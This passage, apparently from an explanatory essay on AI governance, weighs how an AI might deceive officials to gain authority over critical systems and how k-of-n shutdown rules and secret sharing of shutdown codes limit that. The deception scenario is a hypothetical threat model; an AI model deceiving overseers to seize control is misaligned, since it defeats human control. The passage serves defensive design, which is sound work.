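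Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is uncertain and gives people a chance to notice the attacker. An AI that approaches 1,000 officials, with a one-in-1,000 chance of deceiving each, has about a 63 per cent chance of deceiving at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But if one in 20 of the others reports the approach, somebody will almost certainly report it within the first 100 attempts. Those reports help only if they reach someone who connects them and can warn everyone else. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), a position paper, argues that the key question is whether persuasion can quickly give an AI authority over critical systems. Deceiving one official matters much less if that official can't act alone.

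### Does dispersed authority help?

Mosaic defence, which lets commanders act alone, made Iran harder to paralyse, but each of those commanders is another target for an attacker that can deceive people. A government can reduce this risk by spreading authority among several people and requiring some of them to agree before acting.

Suppose nine regional commanders share the authority to shut down a national network. The attacker has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each of them into shutting it down, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being reachable when a shutdown is really needed.

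| How many must agree | Chance that the attacker deceives enough of them | Chance that enough are reachable when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 61% | More than 99.9% |
| Any three | 5% | 97% |
| Any five | 0.1% | 73% |
| All nine | One in a billion | 1% |

Requiring three reduces reliability only slightly and makes deception much less likely to succeed. The figures are invented, and the best number depends on whether a mistaken shutdown or a missed one would do more harm.

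Mathematics can help enforce a rule that at least three commanders must act together to use a shutdown code. In one method, the code is the height at which a parabola crosses a vertical line, and each commander holds a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the code. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, so with the right arithmetic two commanders learn nothing about the code, even with a superintelligence's help.

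The table assumes that the commanders judge independently. As with the two-person rule, each therefore needs separate evidence, such as a local engineer's inspection. The number who must agree can also vary with the decision. One commander could disconnect a single base for an hour, while an attack on another country would need an order from a lawful national leader, authenticated by several people.
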